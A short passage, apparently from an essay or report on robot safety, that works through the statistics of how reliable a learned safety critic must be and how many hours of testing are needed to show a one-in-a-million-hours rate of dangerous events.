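By a rough calculation, a typical critic falls far short of that level of reliability. Suppose a policy proposes an action that would injure someone once every 100 hours, and the critic misses 2% of such actions. One dangerous action then gets through every 5,000 hours, which is 200 times the target rate of once in a million hours. To reach the target, the critic could miss only one dangerous action in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 realistic examples of dangerous actions without a miss, far more than the 598 unsafe actions that Mootz and colleagues used for calibration.

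Without a separate safety part, evidence of safety has to come from testing the whole robot. To show with the same confidence that a retrained policy causes fewer than one dangerous event per million hours, testers would need about 3 million hours of operation without such an event. That is over 340 years for a single robot, or about four months of nonstop work for a fleet of 1,000, and the count would restart after each retraining. Simulation could provide those hours much faster, but only for hazards that the simulator reproduces accurately.
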